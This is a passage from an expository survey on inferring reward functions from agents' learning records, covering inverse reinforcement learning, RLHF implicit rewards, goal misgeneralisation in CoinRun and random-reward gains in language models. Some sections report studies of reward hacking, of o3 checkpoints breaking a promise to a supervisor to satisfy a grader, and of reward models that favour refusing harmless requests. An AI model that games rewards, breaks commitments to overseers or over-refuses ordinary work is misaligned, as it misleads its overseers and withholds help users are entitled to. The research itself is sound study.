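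Later methods relax some of the assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* replaces the weighted sum with a neural network and treats 15 successive trajectories as if they came from one policy. Larger bundles provide more data about each policy but mix policies that differ more. In a 7-by-7 grid, an agent trained on the recovered reward averaged 57.8, about the same as the learner's 57.5. Estimates varied most for squares that the learner rarely visited, which is a concern if the new agent is meant to go somewhere unfamiliar. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes an observer that estimates the reward while several gradient-based learners are still running and has no control over what they try.

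### A penalty the trainer forgot

LOGEL recovers the weights that multiplied the features during training. For an artificial learner, these are the weights the trainer wrote, and the equations include no term for what the trainer meant.

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to deliver parcels around a house without breaking anything, and would give up four deliveries to prevent one breakage. The intended weights are 1 for deliveries and −4 for breakages. The trainer forgets about breakages and writes a reward with weights of 1 and 0.

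The robot's policy has two parameters, its speed and the distance it keeps from the furniture. An extra unit of speed adds 2 deliveries and 1 breakage. An extra unit of distance costs 1 delivery and prevents 1 breakage. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises speed by 0.2 and reduces distance by 0.1. After dividing by the learning rate, the observer has two equations:

2ω₁ + ω₂ = 2

−ω₁ − ω₂ = −1

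The solution is ω₁ = 1 and ω₂ = 0. Under the intended weights, the robot would have slowed down by 0.2 and kept 0.3 further away, so the observer has good evidence that training gives breakages no weight. Further updates will support the same conclusion.

In one respect, this answer is better than the one time ranking might give. The update raises deliveries by about 0.5 and breakages by about 0.3, so an observer who knew only that later behaviour was better could conclude that breaking things is good. LOGEL accounts for how each parameter affects each feature, so it correctly finds that breakages have zero weight in the training reward.

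The observer's total error has two parts. The *estimation error* is the gap between the inferred reward and the training reward, and the *inherited error* is the gap between the training reward and the intended goal. Ramponi and colleagues' bound covers only the estimation error. More trajectories could bring the estimation error close to zero, but the robot's reward would still be missing a penalty of 4.

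Learners that do not follow a gradient pose the same problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study learners whose choices settle into a pattern in which better actions are exponentially more likely. They prove that an observer who knows the sum of the rewards over all actions can estimate the whole reward function ever more closely by matching how often the learner takes each action. But the estimate will omit anything the trainer left out of the reward function.

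### What else the estimate absorbs

An observer recovers whatever drove the agent's updates, and the written reward may be only part of that. *Inverse Online Learning* (2022) similarly cautions that, in inverse reinforcement learning generally, the inferred reward need not be the true one and may just be a compact description of the policy.

Shaping bonuses are one example. Jacq and colleagues' method cannot separate a bonus of the cancelling form f(s) − γE[f(s′)] from the rest of the reward, but such a bonus does not harm the optimal policy. The points in CoastRunners did not cancel, and an observer of the boat would count them at full value as part of the objective.

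An entropy bonus can also distort the estimate if the observer doesn't allow for it. Let g be the gradient of any extra term in the learner's objective, so that each update is ηₜ(Dₜω + gₜ). Substituting this into the least-squares formula gives

ω̂ = ω + (Σ ηₜ²DₜᵀDₜ)⁻¹ (Σ ηₜ²Dₜᵀgₜ)

The recovered feature weights include any part of the extra term that resembles an effect of the features. Suppose the delivery robot has more routes to choose from when it stays away from the furniture, so an entropy bonus pushes its distance parameter up slightly, with g = (0, 0.1). The observer then recovers weights of 1.1 and −0.2. These include a small penalty for breakages that the trainer never wrote, which the observer might take as a sign that the trainer cared about breakages.

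Penalties for leaving a reference policy are common in training language models, programs that produce text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's comparisons scores each response, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. The trainer usually subtracts β times the KL divergence from the original model, so that the new model does not drift too far. The best policy for this combined objective is

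π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π₀ the original model, and Z(x) a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives R(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x). The logarithm of the ratio is the *implicit reward*.

An observer who infers the reward from ln π alone will count the original model's tendencies as part of it. If the original model was nine times as likely to produce one greeting as another, and the reward model scored both equally, the new model will keep that ratio. The observer would wrongly infer a reward difference of β ln 9. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) describes a related mixture in models trained to imitate expert text, where the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) combines the task reward with a shaping term whose intermediate values cancel only when summed over the text.

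### Rewards recovered from language models

Several groups have tried to recover the reward behind a fine-tuned language model by comparing its outputs with those of the original model. Their learning record is very short and consists of one policy from before fine-tuning and one from after.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to recover a language model's training reward. It is now mainly of historical interest because their Pythia models had only 70 million and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by training a simple scoring layer to rank non-toxic sentences above toxic ones by a clear margin. On 500 held-out comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, the recovered rewards were 84.2 per cent accurate for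 the smaller model and 88.5 per cent for the larger.

Both inferred rewards predicted the labels slightly better than the training reward did, probably because the scoring layer learned from batches of 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences, whose labels added information that did not come from the fine-tuned model. Without that added information, the result would seem to count against the view that progress reveals only the trainer's reward, since a copy of a proxy should not predict toxicity better than the proxy itself.

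Fine-tuning the smaller model on its recovered reward reduced toxic outputs on a standard set of prompts from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, while fine-tuning it on the original reward reduced them to 6.7 per cent. The larger model barely changed under either reward. When the original fine-tuning had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model was no better than guessing, and training on it increased toxic outputs to 16.5 per cent.

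The recovered rewards were also ambiguous. Sixty rounds of training produced 60 different rewards. Among those that classified about equally well, some mainly penalised toxicity while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because the rewards might represent a range of human preferences. But all 60 came from the same fine-tuned model, so the variety is better evidence of the observer's uncertainty than of disagreement between people.

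The same group tried to reduce the ambiguity a year later. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to pairs of outputs that the recovered reward put in the wrong order or scored almost equally. A model retrained on the resulting reward produced toxic text about 6 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent with standard methods and 4 per cent with the original reward. They also prove that the extra constraints leave fewer candidate rewards, which helps only if the correct reward is still among them. They acknowledge that the method may treat nearly equal scores as an error when the outputs really are almost equally good.

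Their figures also show that a reward can separate outputs well without being close to the training reward. The variant that best told the two models' outputs apart had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.80, against 0.76 for the standard method it was based on. But it was farther from the training reward, at a distance of 0.82 against 0.71, although they claim the opposite in the text. A variant that used toxicity labels to find the errors reduced the distance to 0.63.

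Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report the closest reconstructions so far in *IR³*. They trained a network to pick out a fine-tuned model's response from among four by the original model. This comparison removes the original model's own tendencies from the estimate. Across five reward models used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B, the rank correlation between recovered and training rewards was 0.81 to 0.89. A judge preferred new models trained on the recovered rewards in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons with the models fine-tuned on the training rewards, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

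The recovered rewards included the flaws of the training rewards. Beigi and colleagues broke the recovered rewards down into interpretable features. In one setting they found 22 features that rewarded wordiness, repetition, needless caveats and padding, and in another, 19 that rewarded refusing, hedging and talking about safety. Penalising the offending features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. In a third setting, it reduced the gap between the proxy and a *gold score*, the experiment's stand-in for the intended goal, from 1.86 to 0.41.

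To decide which features were flaws, however, Beigi and colleagues needed examples of responses that already had high scores for bad reasons. They estimate that 100 to 500 examples are enough, but somebody has to recognise the problem before the examples can be collected.

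## The view that progress reveals the learner's own tendencies

The first two views treat improvement as movement towards the trainer's goal or the trainer's reward. On a third view, reward strengthens whatever the learner was doing when the reward arrived, so the learning record shows which behaviours the learner was inclined towards and which of them were rewarded. The reward behind the improvement may not predict well what the learner will do next.

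### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so each update strengthens the computations that spot rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates, but its training has not strengthened a tendency to seek the button.

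The argument applies to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which make rewarded actions more likely in similar situations. It assumes that the learner isn't already acting on thoughts about reward when training starts and doesn't press the button by accident while exploring. Turner thinks theorems guaranteeing that a learner will reach the optimal policy are irrelevant here, because they require the learner to try everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

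A common reply is that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training equally favours agents that go to red objects and agents that go to the goal.

Only the second of these two claims should worry an observer. A robot that ignored the button but tidied every house it entered would support the first claim, yet a reward for tidiness would predict its behaviour very well. A robot that had learned to approach red things would not be predictable in that way.

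The main objection, which the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* attributes to the writer Gwern, is that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. An agent that plans by searching for high-reward actions is an obvious candidate. Language models are another, since they have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since conceded that he overlooked this in 2022, and that training might strengthen a model's thoughts about reward. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a model that would rather have the reward than finish the task.

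*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this. The researchers took checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader (the program that scores the model's outputs) rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other said that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished at all costs. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and was tempted to break the promise. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader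 rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

So Turner's argument doesn't show that trained models never care what gets rewarded. During training, the models also became more sensitive to the grader on matters as trivial as quotation marks, although the evidence was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. The method doesn't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that uses it as a means to something else. The training record would not have revealed the tendency, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so Højmark and colleagues had to change the models' beliefs to see the difference.

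### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with a close counterpart to Turner's red object. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a learner keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the PPO agents learned to reach it reliably. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

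Here the training reward matched the intended goal, unlike in CoastRunners, where the boat's reward was at fault. The trainer wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, but the learner's own aim was different.

Nothing in the training scores could have warned the trainer. Consider one agent that would look for the coin anywhere and another that simply runs right. On the training levels both finish beside the wall with the coin and 10 points, so their training curves look the same. The updates can't separate them either. In its simplest form, a policy-gradient update after a trajectory τ is

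Δθ ∝ R(τ) Σₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)

The reward affects each update only through the number R(τ). If the trainer had given 10 points for touching the end wall instead of the coin, R(τ) would have been unchanged for every trajectory. With the same random seed, every update and the entire learning record would also have been unchanged. Langosco and colleagues compare this with the ambiguity of inferred rewards in inverse reinforcement learning.

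The agents did sometimes get the moved coin. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels got it 59.13 per cent of the time. But a baseline agent got it 55.50 per cent of the time, so the trained agent probably got most of those coins only because they were on its path. Other evidence also suggests that the coin had little effect on these agents. A PPO agent has a "critic" that estimates future reward, and across 950 images the coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, also found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

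It isn't clear that the agent had one aim. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the policy kept moving the agent right, straight through the wall, all 114 times it got there. "Move right" is the learner's own aim, because it predicts what the agent does, but someone who examined only the critic would have said the aim was to reach the wall.

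Goal misgeneralisation became much less common when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. When levels where running right misses the coin are rarer, there is less pressure to learn the difference between running right and getting the coin, a problem that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses. If only one level in a thousand has the coin elsewhere, an agent that always runs right loses at most a thousandth of the available reward.

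In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, including those it had no use for. An observer of the training would have seen the agent pursue keys more and more, and might reasonably have concluded that the trainer was rewarding it for collecting them.

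### The same shortcut in language models

CoinRun is now mainly a historical example, since its agents were small networks trained from scratch on one game. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a similar ambiguity for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A during training. Only correct answers earned reward, but a model could find them by solving the problem or by choosing A.

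After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 per cent of the time on a test with shuffled options and got 26 per cent right, about the same as guessing. The same model got 67 per cent right when the training options had been shuffled too. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent. The larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, were mostly unaffected. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B is bigger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

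Some models worked out the right number but still chose A. A language-model judge found this in 66 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, though a cruder check of the final number in the working found it in only 19 per cent. The habit of choosing A also spread to a question with a harmful option and an honest one. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option 84 per cent of the time when it was at A, and never when it was at B. An observer who saw only the version with the harmful option at A would have wrongly concluded that the model had harmful values.

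Why would training favour the shortcut when solving the problem earns just as much? Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a simple model. Suppose a learner is a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and training changes only the weights. If the weights come from scores ηᵢ through a softmax (each weight is proportional to exp ηᵢ), gradient ascent changes the scores at the rate

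dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the mixture's average reward. Policies that earn less than the average lose ground. Among policies that earn the same, the one that started with more weight gains faster.

In CoinRun, suppose the learner starts with weights of 0.3 for running right, 0.1 for seeking the coin and 0.6 for wandering about, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.4, so the score for running right rises at a rate of 0.18 and the score for seeking the coin at 0.06. Both behaviours earn the same reward, so the difference comes from the learner's stronger initial tendency to run right.

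Barzdukas and colleagues also tested the idea on a small Gemma model. They first taught it to act as a mixture of two characters. One answered science questions labelled A and refused the same questions labelled B, and the other did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on the B questions fell from 40 per cent to zero. The set-up is highly artificial, but it shows that steady improvement can hide a total failure on the same questions under a different label.

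A learner's relevant tendencies may also have formed before the observer's record begins. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then another. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. An observer who started watching at the second stage would have no way to explain them. The agents generally chose by shape more than colour, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Such tendencies evidently vary between learners, so an observer can't simply take them from studies of other agents.

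### Better mathematics from random rewards

In all these cases the reward carried some information about the task, but *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed even that. The paper used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer, and replaced the check with progressively worse substitutes. Its main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, before this training. The table shows the model's gains.

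| Reward | What earned it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer that the original model favoured | 24.1 |
| Random | The toss of a coin | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved under every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random and incorrect rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training cutoff, the true reward was clearly better even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the substitute rewards changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

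Shao and colleagues investigated one explanation most closely, the Qwen mathematics models' habit of writing Python code in their answers. Before any reinforcement learning, 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers included such code, although the model could not run it. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and the others 28 per cent. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to 95.6 per cent. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same prompt lowered Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

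Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same question, and with random rewards these scores average out to zero. But once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, clipping makes GRPO ignore further updates in the same direction. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to the lower limit of 0.72 but can never reach the upper limit of 1.08. GRPO therefore applies upward updates to likely tokens in full but ignores some downward ones. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady gains disappeared and the results varied by chance.

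Shao and colleagues' revised paper presents clipping as the explanation and says that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Other papers disagree about what the training brought out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable Qwen results to contamination, meaning that test problems had leaked into the model's earlier training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also describes shortcuts to memorised answers and traces them to particular layers of the network. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), however, the researchers believe their training data was free of overlap, and find that clipped random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that noisy rewards help mainly on tasks a model is already good at. On any of these accounts, much of what improved the scores was in the model before it was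 trained on the reward.

An observer of the random-reward run would see a model that gets more problems right and writes more Python as training goes on. Time ranking would favour both. The implicit reward would also look informative. The share of answers with code rose from 65 to 95.6 per cent and the share without fell from 35 to 4.4 per cent, so the difference in implicit reward between the two kinds of answer is

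ln(0.956/0.65) − ln(0.044/0.35) ≈ 2.5

The trainer was assigning rewards at random, so the real difference in expected reward was zero. The observer would still conclude that the trainer was rewarding correct answers, the use of Python, or both.

The run with the true reward left a somewhat different record. The model's use of code rose sharply at first, then gradually declined as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. An observer with both records might notice the difference, but one with only the record of the random run would have nothing to compare it with.

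### What people read into a learning robot

People who watch a learning agent also describe goals that its reward doesn't contain. In the interviews for *Can you see how I learn?*, nine people watched a simulated agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes. One inferred that it was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward didn't include safety. The inference was reasonable, because an agent that falls into a hole never reaches the exit, so it had to learn some caution. But the inference describes the agent's behaviour, and would mislead anyone who took it for the trainer's reward.

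In the larger study, 34 participants gave 816 written answers about the two robots. By the last videos, almost none of the answers still described a robot as trying to learn about its environment. The robots' rewards had not changed, so the participants were apparently inferring goals from what the robot was doing at that stage.

This is only weak evidence about whether people can work out a reward from progress, because the researchers told these participants the robots' objectives and rewards before showing them the videos. It does suggest that knowing the reward doesn't stop people from seeing other goals in the behaviour.

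### The reply from the trainer's-reward view

Someone who thinks that progress reveals the trainer's reward can accept all of this and attribute the mistake to the observer's model of learning. LOGEL, for example, assumes that the learner follows the gradient of its expected return, which GRPO with clipping doesn't quite do. The clipping acts like the extra term g in the earlier analysis, and under random rewards it accounts for all of the systematic change. An observer who knew about the clipping could correct for it, and might then correctly infer that neither Python nor correct answers had increased the reward.

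The answer is different for CoinRun, because there the updates did follow the reward. An observer who concluded that the trainer gave 10 points for reaching the end of the level would be right about every level in the record. The observer would be wrong to expect that description to hold after the coin moved, and a perfect account of the update rule would not prevent this mistake.

None of this helps the observer find the intended goal. The CoinRun trainer wanted the coin, but the agents' behaviour on new levels suggested a different goal. Someone who watched Qwen improve and guessed that its trainer wanted correct answers might happen to be right, but the improvement would be poor evidence, because the model also gained 24.1 points when its trainer rewarded only wrong answers.

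## Whether a learning record can tell the three objectives apart

An observer can separate the intended goal, the training reward and the learner's own aim only if they favour different behaviour somewhere in the record. On the CoinRun training levels, they never did. In the boat race, they seem to have favoured the same behaviour at first and different behaviour later. This change may hinder the observer, even though it would be expected to help, and a version of the race with invented numbers shows why.

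### The boat race in numbers

Suppose the observer records c, the share of the course completed, and h, the number of targets hit, for each trajectory. The boat has produced four trajectories so far, and there are two things it has not yet tried.

| Behaviour | Course completed, c | Targets hit, h |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Trajectory 2 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Trajectory 3 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Trajectory 4 | 0.7 | 12 |
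| Finishing the race (untried) | 1 | 15 |
| Looping in the lagoon (untried) | 0.2 | 60 |

The trainer wants the boat to complete the course, which c alone measures, but the training reward is h alone. Both measures put the four trajectories in the same order, because a boat that gets further also passes more targets. The observer assumes the real reward is a weighted sum, w₁c + w₂h, and looks for weights that reproduce that order.

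From each trajectory to the next, c rises by 0.2 and h rises by 3 or 4. The weights therefore fit if 0.2w₁ + 3w₂ and 0.2w₁ + 4w₂ are both positive. Many pairs (w₁, w₂) meet this condition, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). So do (−10, 1), which penalises getting round the course, and (30, −1), which penalises hitting targets.

These rewards rank the untried behaviours differently. Finishing is worth w₁ + 15w₂ and looping is worth 0.2w₁ + 60w₂. If targets have a positive weight, finishing is worth more only when w₁ is more than 56.25 times w₂. An observer is unlikely to arrive at such a ratio by accident. One who rescales c and h to cover the same range in the record and weights them equally gets a ratio of only about 17.

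Still, the intended goal remains a candidate at this point. Then the boat discovers the lagoon, and a later checkpoint completes 0.2 of the course and hits 40 targets. Time ranking places this above trajectory 4, which requires

0.2w₁ + 40w₂ > 0.7w₁ + 12w₂

or w₁ < 56w₂. Together with the earlier conditions, this means that w₂ is positive and that the ratio lies between −15 and 56. Finishing needed more than 56.25. Every weighted sum that fits the record now prefers looping, so watching the boat make more progress has ruled out the intended goal.

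56 and 56.25 are close only by coincidence. If the later checkpoint had hit 41 targets, the limit would have been 58, and a few rewards that favor finishing would have fit the learning record. A reward for c alone still would not have fit, because any later trajectory that covers less of the course contradicts it.

The observer might allow for occasional lapses and treat the later checkpoint as one. The five trajectories make ten pairs. A reward for c alone puts three of these pairs in the wrong order, while a reward for h alone puts none in the wrong order. If the next dozen checkpoints also circle in the lagoon, calling them lapses will seem unjustified.

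If the observer allows a more flexible kind of reward, the intended goal can fit the record again, but the record gives no evidence for it. Suppose the observer adds a bonus of 1,000 for crossing the finish line to a reward for hitting targets. No trajectory in the record crosses the line, so the bonus leaves all five returns unchanged and the reward still fits. A penalty of 1,000 would fit just as well. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general theorem for agents that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, showing that behaviour in a fixed environment does not constrain the reward for things the agent never does.

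The learner's own aim is just as hard to identify. Let ℓ be 1 for a trajectory spent in the lagoon and 0 for the others. The reward c + ℓ gives the five trajectories returns of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2, which is the right order, even though it puts no weight on targets. This could be the reward of the boat that keeps circling in an empty lagoon.

An observer who could see the boat's parameters change, as LOGEL's observer can, might find that h has all the weight even before the boat reaches the lagoon, but this would identify only the training reward.

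### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the learner's policy exactly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping bonuses of the cancelling kind never change which policies are optimal. The trainer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

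F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is the share of the course behind the boat and there is no discounting, the boat gains 0.1 for advancing a tenth of the course and loses 0.1 for drifting back the same distance. Returning to its starting point therefore earns it nothing overall, whereas circling the lagoon in CoastRunners does earn reward. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lack this form. They also show that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is safe unless the trainer knows more about the environment.

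A learning record might seem likely to expose such a bonus, since the purpose of shaping is to make a learner improve faster. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows why it may not. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from each action, and after each move it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error

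r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

One agent receives the bonus and starts with every estimate at zero. Another receives no bonus but starts with its estimates equal to Φ(s). If each earns a reward of 1 for moving from a state with a potential of 2 to one with a potential of 5, again without discounting, both have an error of 4. The error is 1 + 3 + 0 − 0 for the agent with the bonus and 1 + 5 − 2 for the agent without it.

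Wiewiora proves that the corrections stay equal as long as the two agents have the same experiences. Most methods of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state, so the agents also choose each action with the same probability throughout training. The two agents can therefore leave the same record, and an observer who doesn't know the starting estimates cannot tell whether the trainer rewarded progress towards certain states or the learner started with high estimates for them. The proof covers Q-learning and related algorithms, not policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

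Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much remains unknown about an agent that maximises its reward plus an entropy bonus with weight α. For any function v(s), the reward

R(s, a) = α ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

explains the policy π perfectly. With ten states and four actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 of them, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and the ten values of v are missing. The policy shows how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, but not whether the preferred action pays immediately or leads somewhere that pays later. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is". Jacq and colleagues' formula uses two successive policies, and it leaves the same kind of function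 undetermined.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) count data as good enough for a given use if all the rewards that would have produced the same data lead to the same result in that use. Most of the kinds of data they study pass this test when the use is to find an optimal policy in the same environment. An exception is an error-free ranking of trajectories, which time ranking is supposed to be.

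A ranking gives the order of the returns but not the distances between them. Suppose three trips by the boat have returns of 0, 1 and 10 under one reward and 0, 9 and 10 under another. The ranking is the same under both. A risky shortcut that leads to the best trip half the time and the worst trip otherwise has an expected return of 5 under either reward, which is better than the middle trip under the first reward but worse under the second.

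Noisy comparisons can contain more information than noiseless ones. If a judge makes more mistakes when two returns are close, the frequency of the mistakes shows how close they are. T-REX's loss assumes this kind of noise, but the dates in a learning record always order a given pair of checkpoints the same way, so there are no mistakes to count. The theorems also allow for comparisons between all possible trajectories, whereas a record contains only those the learner produced.

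The ambiguity can become almost total when the environment changes. If steering left has always taken the boat into the lagoon, the record may show what steering left is worth when it leads there, but not what it would be worth if a new barrier sent the boat into open water. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can fit everything an observer could learn from the agent's Q-values in one environment, yet assign any values to actions whose effects differ in another environment. This result applies to rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to, and simpler rewards leave less ambiguity.

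### Wanting something and being bad at it

The theorems so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, the process that turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The observer sees only π. If the observer can choose any planner, any reward fits, because one possible planner returns π for every reward.

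Three explanations fit a boat that circles in the lagoon. It may be competently pursuing the objective of hitting targets, it may have the objective of finishing but mistake the lagoon for a short cut, or it may have the objective of avoiding targets but always choose the worst action by that objective. An explanation of the third kind exists for any behaviour, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged.

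Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably lead the observer to the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that some of the simplest pairs are useless. One pairs a planner that always produces π with a reward of zero. Another pairs a planner that chooses the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. Each is hardly longer than a description of π itself. The reverse of the correct explanation is also about as simple as the correct one. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and the claim that a sensible account of human preferences would be much longer is a conjecture. Even if that conjecture is false, simplicity does not reliably favor the correct explanation over its reverse, and watching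 the agent in more environments does not necessarily rule out the reverse.

The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that do not come from the behaviour. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about what other people want, so they presumably share such assumptions. The assumption that the learner is getting better is also normative, because a learner that got steadily worse at maximising −R would leave the same record as one that got steadily better at maximising R.

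This objection has less force against an observer of a computer program than against an observer of a person, because someone with the training code can check, rather than assume, that the updates tend to raise the expected return. But the same difficulty arises with the trainer, since the training reward depends on both the trainer's intended goal and their skill at writing rewards. A skilful trainer who wanted targets hit and a careless one who wanted the race finished could have written the same scoring rule. The two boats would then leave the same record, and even a complete understanding of PPO would not show which trainer wrote the rule.

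Most observers have a roughly correct model of the learner, so the question is how much its errors matter. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies three standard models of behaviour. The model of a perfectly optimal agent is very sensitive to errors, while the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, is robust to moderate ones. None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the environment responds to actions.

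Suppose the training reward does include 50 points for finishing, but the finish is 60 steps away and the boat can hit a target worth 1 point straight away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted value of finishing is less than 0.1 points, so the boat takes the target. An observer who believes the discount factor is 0.99 will infer from this choice that the reward for finishing is at most about 1.8 points. The observer therefore misses the intended goal even though the trainer put it into the training reward.

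Accurate predictions do not protect an observer from this sort of mistake. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. They also simulated observers watching someone who has nine days to do a tedious job and leaves it until the last. After six days, an observer that assumed rational planning was very confident that she didn't care about the job. An observer that allowed for procrastination never became confident of that. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that nobody will ever fully eliminate ambiguity or errors in the model, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

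### Guarantees for an observer of a learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' paper of May 2026 addresses the observer's problem most directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove what an observer can and cannot infer from two kinds of learner. The simplest case has a fixed set of actions and no changing states. If a\* is the best action, the learner's regret after T steps is

Reg(T) = T·R\*(a\*) − Σₜ R\*(aₜ)

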